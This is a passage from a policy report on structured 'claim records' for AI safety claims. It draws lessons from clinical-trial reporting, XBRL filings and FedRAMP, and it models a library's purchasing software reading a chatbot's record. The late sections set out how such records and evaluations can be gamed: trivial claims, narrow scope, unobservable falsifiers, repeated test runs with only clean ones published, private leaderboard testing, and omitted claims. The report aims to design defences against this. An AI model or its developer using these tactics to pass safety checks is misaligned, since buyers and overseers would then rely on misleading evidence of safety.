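On the whole, the patterns DeVito and colleagues found fit neglect better than concealment. Companies, which have the most to lose from a bad result, were more likely than universities to report on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which is what one would expect if reporting mainly requires trained staff. But once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it. Companies may be holding back a small number of awkward results, or some of the firms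 may have closed.

Some late results are also legal, because a sponsor seeking approval for a new product can delay its results until two years after the primary completion date. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials with such a delay, but not every analysis does. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reports that studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year on average to post results. That average alone doesn't show how many sponsors broke the law.

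Reporting seems to have improved since 2019. Malički and colleagues write that 78% of 25,691 trials had reported results on time as of April 2025, citing a public website that DeVito's team set up to track the rule. But that figure may include late results. If it does, the increase from 64% doesn't show that sponsors have become faster, because the share of trials with results tends to grow as older trials eventually report.

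On 30 March 2026 the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or hadn't cleared the library's review. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) had found no results for 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the rule. The messages asked for voluntary compliance, and the agency described them as an extra step before any formal action.

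Formal action starts with a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem. A Notice of Noncompliance may follow, and a sponsor that still hasn't complied 30 days later faces a daily fine. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the maximum fine to $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a trial a year overdue. The FDA also lists loss of grant funding, court orders and criminal prosecution as possible sanctions.

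The agency has rarely gone beyond the first step. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. The FDA still hadn't issued a fine by October 2025 (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*). It has continued to send letters, most recently to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In Europe, sponsors post only 48% of results on time, and the European Medicines Agency has new enforcement measures to address this (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*).

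Milder pressure may still work. Califf and colleagues call the FDA's notices "very effective" for the trials that receive them, though they were describing their own agency's work and gave no comparison group. Keyes and colleagues surveyed US universities in 2023 and found that 68% had a policy on reporting results, up from 35% in a survey six years earlier, and that median staffing for this work had risen from 8% to 50% of a full-time post. They also cite large improvements at 40 institutions after the news site STAT published their compliance figures by name. Those institutions may have improved anyway, because the new rule gave them all a reason to. The FDA could have tested its March messages by sending them to a random half of the sponsors first, but it contacted everyone on the same day.

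### Where AI tests differ from trials

A clinical trial is hard to start in secret because an ethics board has to approve it, hospitals recruit for it and patients sign consent forms. These traces make it possible to look for unregistered trials. At about 60% of the institutions that Keyes and colleagues surveyed, support staff monitor whether researchers have registered the trials that the ethics board approved. M's developer could run 2,000 requests on its own computers without leaving any comparable trace. There would therefore be no outside list to check a registry of AI tests against, which makes it easier to register only the tests that went well.

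Several parties can also confirm when a trial's first participant enrols, so the journals could require registration before that date. For AI, the closest equivalent is the date when an outside tester first gets access to a model, because the tester can confirm it, although the developer may already have run its own tests by then.

Journals had power because researchers need to publish in them. AI developers don't, so a regulator, an insurer or a large customer would have to do the refusing. Journals want to publish important trials, and COMPare found that several of them overlooked breaches of a guideline they had publicly endorsed. A customer eager to use M has a similar reason not to look too closely at its record.

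AI systems also change faster than drugs, so the results need to be public by the time of release. A drug's chemical formula stays the same throughout a trial and usually for decades afterwards, so results that arrive a year late still describe the product that patients take. M's record covers three months. If its developer had a year to post the results, they would arrive long after the claim had expired and perhaps after M 3.1 had been withdrawn.

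AI has an advantage over medicine in that its tests can be easier to repeat. Nobody can repeat a heart trial with thousands of patients just to check a suspicious result, so medicine depends heavily on what the original researchers chose to report. Repeating M's test would be cheap. That makes it easier for a developer to rerun the test and hide bad runs, but it also lets an outsider expose them if the developer is required to grant access.

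### Lessons for claim records

The change in how trials report deaths suggests giving each important fact its own required field and making people enter a zero when the count is zero. For example, M's record should have a required field for the number of answers the grader couldn't score, so that the developer can't quietly drop awkward answers.

Promises and results also need to be in the same format. Software can find overdue trials because the deadline depends on a few dates and categories in the registry. COMPare's reviewers needed hours per trial because the planned and reported outcomes were in separate documents and worded differently. If M's system card drew its figures from the claim record, a program could flag any change to the metric, grader or number of requests, and would only need to check whether the developer had declared it. Forbidding changes altogether would be a mistake,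 since researchers and developers sometimes discover that their original plan was bad.

The law's treatment of errors is worth copying too. Sponsors are responsible for their entries, so they can't escape a deadline by entering bad data. An AI rule could treat a missing configuration or test date as a breach by the developer instead of leaving outsiders to prove the right value. It would also need to name someone who remains responsible if the developer closes or the evaluation team leaves. Only 34% of the institutions in Keyes and colleagues' survey had a policy for investigators who leave.

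The history of fines suggests that claim records shouldn't rely on a regulator to act case by case. A penalty of $14,724 a day may deter few people if nobody has ever had to pay it. Some consequences could be automatic instead. If M's developer missed the deadline for posting its results, the registry could change the claim's status to "undecided", and any customer whose purchasing software requires a supported claim would stop buying, provided the customer had left that rule switched on.

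## How regulators and software read structured filings

Public companies and firms that sell cloud services to the US government already file structured records for software to read. Public companies file their accounts this way, and researchers have studied errors in those accounts since the requirement began in 2009. The cloud security rules are much newer, and AI companies are among the first to use them.

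### Tagged company accounts

US public companies file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that labels each figure so that software can identify it. The Securities and Exchange Commission phased in the requirement from 2009, starting with the largest companies. In the current version, the labels sit inside the document that people read. Revenue of $4.2 million might look like this:

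```xml
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
   unitRef="USD" scale="6" decimals="-5">4.2</ix:nonFraction>
```

A human reader sees only "4.2". The tag `us-gaap:Revenues` identifies the figure as revenue, the scale of 6 means it is in millions, and the context identifies the company and the year. The tag comes from a taxonomy, a shared dictionary that defines each tag and records which figures should add up to which totals. An independent accounting body maintains the main US taxonomy.

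Validation software can flag an unknown tag, a missing date or a total that doesn't equal its parts. If someone had typed a scale of 9, the file would still be valid, and software would read revenue of $4.2 billion. A comparison with the previous year might catch that mistake. But no check on the file would catch an invented sale with the right tag. Finding one takes an auditor or investigator with access to the company's books.

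*Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first round of structured filings, from about 400 large companies, and found arithmetic errors in about a quarter of the filings. Errors became rarer as companies gained experience, according to *XBRL Mandate: Thousands of Filing Errors and So What?* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013).

Custom tags are a more lasting problem. A company that finds no suitable tag in the taxonomy may create one, but software can't compare figures under that tag with other companies' figures. In *Flex or Break?* (2011), Debreceny and colleagues judged about 40% of the custom tags in a sample of early filings unnecessary because the taxonomy already had an equivalent. In M's record, class R is in effect a custom tag. Software can extract the claim "under 1% of class-R requests", but it can't compare M with a rival whose developer defined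 a different class.

Studies disagree on how much the tags helped investors at first. *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of the first companies to use XBRL. A wider gap suggests that some traders knew more than others, perhaps because only large investors had the software to use the data. Kim, Lim and No (2012) found that share prices became less volatile around the first XBRL filings, which suggests the data helped. Both studies covered the largest companies soon after a financial crisis, so neither is a good guide to the effects today.

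US companies are legally responsible for their tags, as they are for the rest of the filing, but their auditors don't have to check the tagging. People choose the tags and vouch for the numbers, and software checks the format and the sums.

### OSCAL and the cloud providers that didn't use it

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services before agencies use them. For most of the program's history, providers described their security in long prose documents, which officials read. At the start of the 2025 financial year, final authorizations under this process were taking more than a year, and only a little over 350 services had completed it in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025).

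The intended remedy was OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, compare it to the standard shipping container. OSCAL has seven kinds of document. For a requirement such as limiting failed login attempts, they would work as follows:

- A catalog states the requirement, and a profile selects it for a given level of security.
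- A component definition describes what a product does to meet it, and a system security plan describes how the whole system does.
- An assessment plan sets out how an assessor will test it, the assessment results record what the assessor found, and a plan of action lists what the provider still has to fix.

Each document can be written in XML, JSON or YAML, and software can convert between them without losing anything. The format has a separate place for the assessor's findings, apart from the provider's claims. M's record has no separate place for an assessor's findings, since its developer supplied every field.

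Iorga and Nguyen describe rapid international adoption and name Google, Amazon's cloud division and the governments of Australia and Singapore among OSCAL's supporters. Yet in 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under its traditional route, Rev5, and not one submission used OSCAL. Agencies couldn't read OSCAL files, so providers had no reason to produce them, and without any files to read, agencies had no reason to buy the software. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) also lists users' complaints about the format, including complexity, a lack of tools and ambiguity. The ambiguity arises because the format is so flexible that two people can represent the same fact differently.

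The White House budget office tried to create demand by requiring agencies' compliance software to read and produce OSCAL, or a successor that FedRAMP chose, by 25 July 2026. Well before the deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs became the first agency to submit a security plan in OSCAL, according to MeriTalk.

In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed to make machine-readable submissions compulsory for providers too. From 30 September it would refuse new Rev5 submissions that weren't machine-readable, and a year later it would revoke the certification of existing services that hadn't switched. Most of the public comments expressed deep concern, and nearly all asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) scaled back the plan. Only services in the highest security class would have to supply full machine-readable data, while the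 other Rev5 services could use semi-structured text. The expected deadlines moved to 2027. FedRAMP also declined to build conversion tools, which it estimated would cost three to five times its budget.

The January proposal included a 1990 warning from NIST, which had reviewed security plans from across the government and couldn't tell whether they were real planning tools "or only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". The Nimrod inquiry made much the same complaint about a safety case. If a plan was written only to meet a submission requirement, converting it to OSCAL would make it easier to search but wouldn't make it a real planning tool.

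### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, starts from measurements rather than written descriptions. A provider reports on a list of Key Security Indicators, such as whether it logs changes and restricts network traffic, and builds automated checks that keep testing them. In the first pilot, FedRAMP asked for a status of true, false or partial for each indicator, with evidence and an outside assessor's verification.

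The rules took effect for new 20x certifications in July 2026, in four classes from A (entry level) to D (the most secure). The certification rules published by FedRAMP (2026) combine several kinds of check:

| Requirement | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks per indicator | Optional | At least 1, recommended | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Independent assessment in the previous 3 months | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
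| Data valid against FedRAMP's JSON schemas | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Provider has verified the package in the previous 7 days | Required | Required | Required | Required |

Class A applicants must instead have completed another recognized security assessment in the past year. In every class, the provider is responsible for the accuracy of the package, even if an assessor or a software tool supplied part of it. FedRAMP no longer lets assessors submit applications for providers, because that had made it unclear who was responsible for the contents.

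The schemas are deliberately light, which avoids some of OSCAL's complexity but leaves more to each provider. The rules are also structured data. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, only the machine-readable version is authoritative, and the web pages that people read are for reference.

Uptake is small but growing. The first pilot received 26 complete submissions, and FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of them during the pilot, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. By 3 November 2026, seven products had full Class A certification and one, from the AI search company Perplexity, had full Class C. Another 12 had pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will,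 2026) reports these November figures and quotes FedRAMP's admission that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products. By comparison, more than 500 services hold Rev5 certifications. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

FedRAMP (2026) reports that reviewers in the second pilot worked faster when submissions had consistent schemas, short explanations of what each piece of evidence was for, and clear criteria for when a check should fail, which are close to falsifiers. It also helped when the assessor had read the code of the automated checks, since a check that always returns "true" would otherwise look like excellent security. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test. The participants were also not typical, because FedRAMP limited entry to firms that had passed the first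 pilot, priority AI services, and a few kinds of tool it particularly needed.

Some of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) are hard to check automatically. Under one, providers should change their systems by redeploying a version-controlled copy instead of editing them directly, "wherever reasonable". Software can count the direct edits, but a person has to decide which were reasonable. Another calls for persistent review of how effective the provider's change procedures are. Software can confirm that a review took place, but not that it was done carefully.

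Even after a product is certified, an official at each agency must authorize it before the agency can use it. Certification also covers only security. Perplexity's certificate is evidence about how the company protects federal data, not about whether its answers are accurate or safe. The real test of the new approach would be to compare security breaches at 20x and Rev5 services, but no one has published such a comparison yet.

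### What AI law requires developers to file

No major AI law requires anything like M's record. The main rules mostly call for prose, sometimes under fixed headings, although several punish false statements.

| Rule | What the developer supplies | Who receives it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation in prose, automatic logs, and a registration form | Authorities on request; most of the registration is public | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, for misleading an authority |
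| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | A documentation form; for the riskiest models, also a prose Model Report | The EU's AI Office; the form is also for firms that build on the model | Under the Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for a misleading reply to a formal request |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model, in prose; incident reports | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
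| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, in prose; incident reports | The public; a state office for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| NIST drafts | Suggested templates and practices | Nobody in particular | None of their own |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. M, a general chatbot, would probably not be subject to these duties until somebody used it for a listed purpose.

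Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation covering the system's design, testing and limits, and must build the system to log events automatically. Zhao points out that the logging article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A provider could keep years of logs that satisfy the article and still be unable to show that a person approved every external email. The most structured part of the Act is its public database of high-risk systems, which has fixed fields and must be machine-readable. Those fields mostly identify the provider, the system and its purpose, so they would help a regulator find M's developer but wouldn't let anyone check a claim about prohibited help.

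General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, and developers can use the voluntary EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form. For the most capable models, developers also give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must describe reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This is the nearest thing to a falsifier in current AI rules, but developers can write it as a paragraph without a number.

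California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports. It takes effect in January 2027.

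The two NIST documents are voluntary guidance. The draft on documentation, by Amironesei and Dunietz, has an optional evaluation field. The other document covers benchmark evaluation and includes a warning, quoted by Zhao, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". Neither creates a registry or requires filing, but a buyer could write either into a contract, and a false answer might then be a breach.

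Punishing false statements without requiring precise ones gives developers a reason to be vague. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "our safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk" was false, and the good-faith exception in SB 53 makes this harder. If the claim in M's record were false, that would be much easier to prove, because the record includes a falsifier. Considering liability alone, a developer's lawyers might well advise it to publish the vague sentence instead. A law could counter this incentive by requiring developers to state the scope and the falsifier, or by giving some legal protection to a developer that states a precise claim and promptly corrects it.

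### Who would check the records

Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. SB 53 fits this description because it holds each developer to a framework that the developer wrote. M's record also fits, so an auditor who confirmed all its figures would show only that M met its maker's standard.

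Neither of the older systems avoids the problem entirely. XBRL's main dictionary comes from an independent body, but companies may add their own tags. FedRAMP chooses the security indicators, but each provider builds the checks that measure them. In both systems, however, the filer starts from a list that someone else wrote.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors set their own criteria instead of validating those a company has already picked. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading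 developers, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception.

For M, an auditor at the lowest level might recount the 11 prohibited answers in the developer's file. Ruling out test runs that the developer never mentioned would require something close to the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A certificate should therefore state its level in a separate field, or a buyer may think the auditor looked for unreported runs when it only recounted the answers.

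They also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, and that governments build auditing into procurement. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies.

At present, the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors would have less to fear from reporting unfavorable findings. According to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies, so it proposes that the government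 supervise private auditors instead of doing the audits itself.

The opt-in fee is the obvious weakness, because a developer that expects a poor result can stay out unless buyers or insurers refuse to deal with developers that don't take part. The assignment rule would also need a way to match auditors to specialized work, since few firms could competently test whether a model helps with nerve agents.

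The UK government has focused on increasing the supply of auditors. Its 2025 assurance roadmap counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and projected growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Independent third-party firms are only a small part of that market, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A larger market would help meet the demand for audits, but auditors competing for clients can lower their standards as well as their prices.

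Independence doesn't guarantee a good test either. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and reports little agreement about the main risks. If several auditors wrote their own versions of class R, their results for M could differ widely even if none of them made a mistake. A shared definition, owned by someone other than the developers, would make the results comparable. Such a definition would be the AI equivalent of a taxonomy, but nobody has written one for most safety claims.

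### A purchasing system reads M's record

Suppose a county library service wants to buy chat accounts on M for its public computers. Its purchasing software fetches M's record from a registry and asks M's service which version it is running. It then applies these rules:

```
Allow a new order only if:
  the signature verifies
  registry status            = "current"
  today's date               < expires             (2027-02-02)
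  live model version         = scope.model_version ("3.1")
  live configuration         = scope.configuration ("chat-default-14")
  evidence.upper_bound_95    < 0.01
Otherwise: hold the order and notify the purchasing officer
```

Before the software can help, a person has to decide whether this is the right record. Its scope covers public chat accounts and single-turn requests in English. The officer must judge whether accounts on shared library computers count as public chat accounts, and whether the record is much use for visitors who hold long conversations or write in Spanish. The library also chooses the 0.01 limit in the last rule. This matches the developer's gate, but a library with many child visitors might want a lower limit.

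On 15 December all six rules pass, and the software releases an order for 50 accounts without anyone looking at it. On 11 January the library orders 20 more. By then the developer has moved all its customers to M 3.2, so the version rule fails and the software holds the order.

The right verdict for M 3.2 is "undecided", and the hold doesn't mean that it is unsafe. The claim about M 3.1 is as well supported as it was in December, but it no longer describes the product on sale. The officer could wait for a new record, ask the developer for continued access to 3.1, or approve the order as an exception. Waiting is not always the cautious choice, because 3.1 is the more dangerous version if the developer released 3.2 to close a newly discovered way round M's refusals.

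The library's 50 existing accounts have also switched to 3.2, along with everyone else's, but the rules cover only new orders. Software could suspend the existing accounts too, but that would interrupt readers' work because of missing paperwork. That decision needs someone who can weigh the disruption against the risk, preferably in advance.

Advance notice would help, and FedRAMP's rules for cloud services suggest a way to provide it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three categories of significant change. The last column adds possible examples for M.

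| Category | Notice to agencies and FedRAMP | Possible example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Regular security patches to M's servers |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | A new login page |
| Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before, then again after the change and after its validation | Replacing M 3.1 with M 3.2 |

Thirty business days is about six weeks, enough for the developer to test 3.2 and for the library to read the new record. An urgent safety fix would need a faster route. The categories are also harder to apply to AI, where a reworded system prompt may matter more than it seems to, and the provider picks the category. The library's software holds orders after any configuration change, so it doesn't rely on the category.

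On 25 January a record for M 3.2 arrives, reporting 9 prohibited answers in 2,000 and an upper bound of 0.78%. Once the officer points the software to the new record, it passes all six of the library's rules. But its scope refers to "class R, definition 5", while the old record used definition 4, and none of the rules compares definitions. If the new definition leaves out a type of request on which M did badly, the drop from 11 to 9 may not be a real improvement. A seventh rule could flag the change, but a person would have to read both definitions to find out whether it matters.

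If the developer had stayed with 3.1, the record would have expired on 2 February, and the software would have held orders from that morning even though nothing about the model had changed. Expiry dates suit software well because enforcing them takes no judgement. The officer would then decide whether a short extension is reasonable. Under a comparable FedRAMP provision, an assessor can refresh a stale outside assessment by reviewing only what has changed, as long as the assessment is no more than nine months old.

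Sometimes the fault will be in how a record is read, not in the record itself. FedRAMP's own schema validator doesn't work properly if a provider's web server has the wrong settings for sharing data. FedRAMP also had to correct issues in its new schemas three weeks after publishing them, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). The library's software should therefore report "could not read the record" separately from "the record fails a rule", and the developer needs someone to call when the software is wrong.

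Challenges to the claim are the hardest to automate. Suppose an outside researcher reports 31 prohibited answers in 2,000 fresh requests, which would meet M's falsifier if the researcher used the same configuration and grader. Software can compare 31 with the threshold of 30, but someone with access to the test has to check whether the configuration and grader match, which may take weeks. In the meantime, the registry could show a status between "current" and "withdrawn". Since July, FedRAMP's public marketplace has had such a status, "In Remediation", for certified services that have a problem to fix. Each buyer could decide in advance whether a disputed record should stop new orders.

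A buyer also has to choose which step of a purchase the record controls. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs doesn't require cloud vendors to have FedRAMP certification before they win a contract. Similarly, the library could sign a contract for M without a valid record and let the software block only account activation. That would let small developers compete before they have paid for testing, but once the library has signed, its staff will be under more pressure to approve an exception.

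Each exception should record the officer's name, a reason and an expiry date, so that it can't become permanent unnoticed. The library should also count exceptions, because if nine in ten holds turn out to be trivial, the officer will start approving all of them unread, including the one that isn't trivial.

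## How claim records can be gamed

Once buyers' software releases orders whenever a record passes its rules, a developer that wants the sale needs a passing record, which isn't quite the same as needing a safe model. Most ways to get a passing record don't involve lying. M's developer could keep every number accurate and still mislead readers through its choice of claim, scope, falsifier, gate or test run, or by not filing a record.

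### Accurate records of little use

The easiest claim to defend is a trivial one. Suppose the requests in class R are so crude that M would give prohibited help in only 0.6% of them with every safeguard switched off. The claim of "under 1%" is then true, but it is no evidence that the safeguards work. Buyers could spot this if the record also had to include M's result on the same requests without safeguards. That would require a second test for every record and, if class R is about something like nerve agents, the developer would have to keep a file of dangerous answers secure.

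A narrow scope can hide a bad result. Suppose the single-turn English requests in M's record make up 40% of the public's class-R requests, and M gives prohibited help in 0.55% of them but in 3% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 2%, twice the limit, even though the record is accurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives a real example. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

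One remedy is to add a field for the share of real use that falls within the claim's scope. Estimating that share would require sampling real conversations, which is impossible before release and hard for outsiders to check afterwards.

A developer can make a falsifier useless by choosing something that nobody outside the company could observe, such as a pattern across all users' private conversations. It can also set the threshold too high. M's falsifier is 30 prohibited answers in 2,000 fresh requests, and a model with a true rate of 2% would trigger it about 96% of the time. With a threshold of 60, the same model would trigger it less than 1% of the time, yet the record would look just as falsifiable. Software could run this calculation for every record if the falsifier were a number in its own field instead of a sentence. Access to the grader is harder to provide, because sharing it also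 helps attackers learn which answers get past it.

A developer can game the gate even if an independent authority timestamps it. Suppose a private pilot puts M's rate near 0.5%. The developer then registers a limit of 1% and runs an honest test on new requests. The dates are genuine and the statistics are sound, but the limit reflects what M could already do rather than how much harm is tolerable. Testers need pilots to find broken graders and to decide how many requests to send, so pilots shouldn't be banned. It would be better for someone other than the developer to set the limit, although an outsider would know less about the system and might set it too high or too low.

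### Twenty attempts at one test

Repeating the test until it passes is worse, because it undermines the statistics too. Take the smallest test that can pass M's gate, which is 299 requests with no prohibited answers, and suppose M's true rate is 1.5%. The chance of at least one clean run is:

```
1 attempt:    0.985^299             = 0.0109
20 attempts:  1 − (1 − 0.0109)^20   = 0.197
```

A single attempt passes about 1% of the time. A developer that makes 20 attempts passes at least once about 20% of the time, and can publish the clean run without mentioning the others. Larger tests are much harder to beat this way:

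| Attempts | 299 requests, none prohibited | 2,000 requests, at most 12 prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 50% | 1% |

The price of the larger test is that honest developers must pay for 2,000 graded answers instead of 299.

A registry that listed all 20 attempts would expose the trick. Readers would see one clean run and 19 others with, on average, a total of about 86 prohibited answers. That is 1.4% of all 5,980 requests, with a 95% lower bound of about 1.2%, which contradicts the claim that the lucky run seemed to support.

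Adding the runs together is fair only if they all tested the same system. A developer that fails the test, fixes M and tries again has acted as it should. The registry could therefore combine only runs with the same configuration hash, but a developer could then restart the count by changing a comma in the system prompt.

A stricter rule would count every attempt at the claim, across all versions, and make each one harder to pass. With 20 attempts, requiring 597 clean requests in each would keep the chance of passing at least once below 5% for a model at the 1% limit. Good models would also pass less often. One with a true rate of 0.5% would pass a given attempt 5% of the time instead of 22%.

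These measures don't help with runs that the developer makes on its own computers and never registers. Requiring registration before the run offers limited protection, because a fixed random seed can make a run repeatable. The developer could try 20 seeds in private, register one that gave a clean run, and then reproduce that run on the record. An outsider can prevent this by drawing the seed and the requests after registration. Drawing them takes little effort, but the outsider then has to run the test or find a way to verify that the developer used them.

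### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have been able to choose among private results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data from several sources on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

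To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. Those scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly attributes the gap between the two copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. With margins of about 20 points on each score, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. But a company that picks its best score benefits from this noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

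LMArena estimates a smaller boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. The two sides agree that selection raises scores but disagree about how much and for how long. The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are weak evidence. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily.

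Some of the gain is also legitimate, because a company that tests 27 versions may find one that really is better. LMArena adds that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may use it. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

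Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap private versions at perhaps three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test many private versions, see the results in confidence and withdraw a version. Instead, if a company releases a model it tested this way, the rules treat the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

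Fresh votes are a good remedy for a leaderboard, where testing continues after release, but the count of 11 prohibited answers in M's record stays the same until someone runs the test again. Another of Arena's rules would suit a claim registry better. Once the test of a public model begins, the operators won't stop it, and they publish the score. A registry could likewise publish every registered run and treat a missing result as a failure. It would need an exception for server crashes, and some developers would falsely report a crash to hide a bad result.

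### Outdated records and missing ones

A developer can also keep a good record while changing the model it describes. Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed customers could use the same version that was on the leaderboard. Arena now requires written confirmation for models that appear there shortly before their public release. If the released model turns out to differ, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be re-evaluated. A written promise takes little effort and gives Arena grounds to act, but somebody still has to notice the difference. Signed reports from trusted hardware would be stronger evidence, though the developer would have to run its whole live service on such hardware.

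The hardest abuse to detect is leaving out a damaging claim. If M does well on prohibited help but often misleads users, its developer can file a careful record about prohibited help and nothing about misleading users. Vishwarupe and colleagues considered a similar problem with their proposed disclosure rules for research papers, which authors might escape by not claiming to have found a dangerous capability. The rules therefore apply to any paper that reports a test for certain dangers, whatever its main finding. Authors who refuse to comply face a request for revision, then a weaker description of their claim in the review, and, in cases of bad faith, rejection.

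This closes one loophole but gives authors a reason to leave the test out of the paper, or not to run it. A regulator could require a minimum set of claims from every developer of a public chatbot. Each claim would need a result or the words "not tested", so that gaps would at least be visible. Somebody would have to keep the list up to date, and small developers would have to pay for tests that may not suit their products. Everyone would also have less reason to look for dangers that aren't on the list.

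Old records can disappear as well. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped receiving contests, while the official list of retired models had 47 entries. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it retires. A claim registry should also list withdrawn records publicly and require a reason for each withdrawal, because a developer would risk little by making a claim it could delete once contradicted.

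### Writing for the software that reads the filing

If software acts on a few fields, developers will concentrate on those fields. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for this behaviour in US companies' annual and quarterly reports, with a main sample of 359,819 filings from 2003 to 2016. To estimate how often software read each company's filings, they counted downloads by web crawlers and by internet addresses that fetched more than 50 companies' filings in one day.

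Companies that expected more machine downloads of their filings made those filings easier for software to process, for instance by using tables that a program could separate from the text. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Ordinary downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability.

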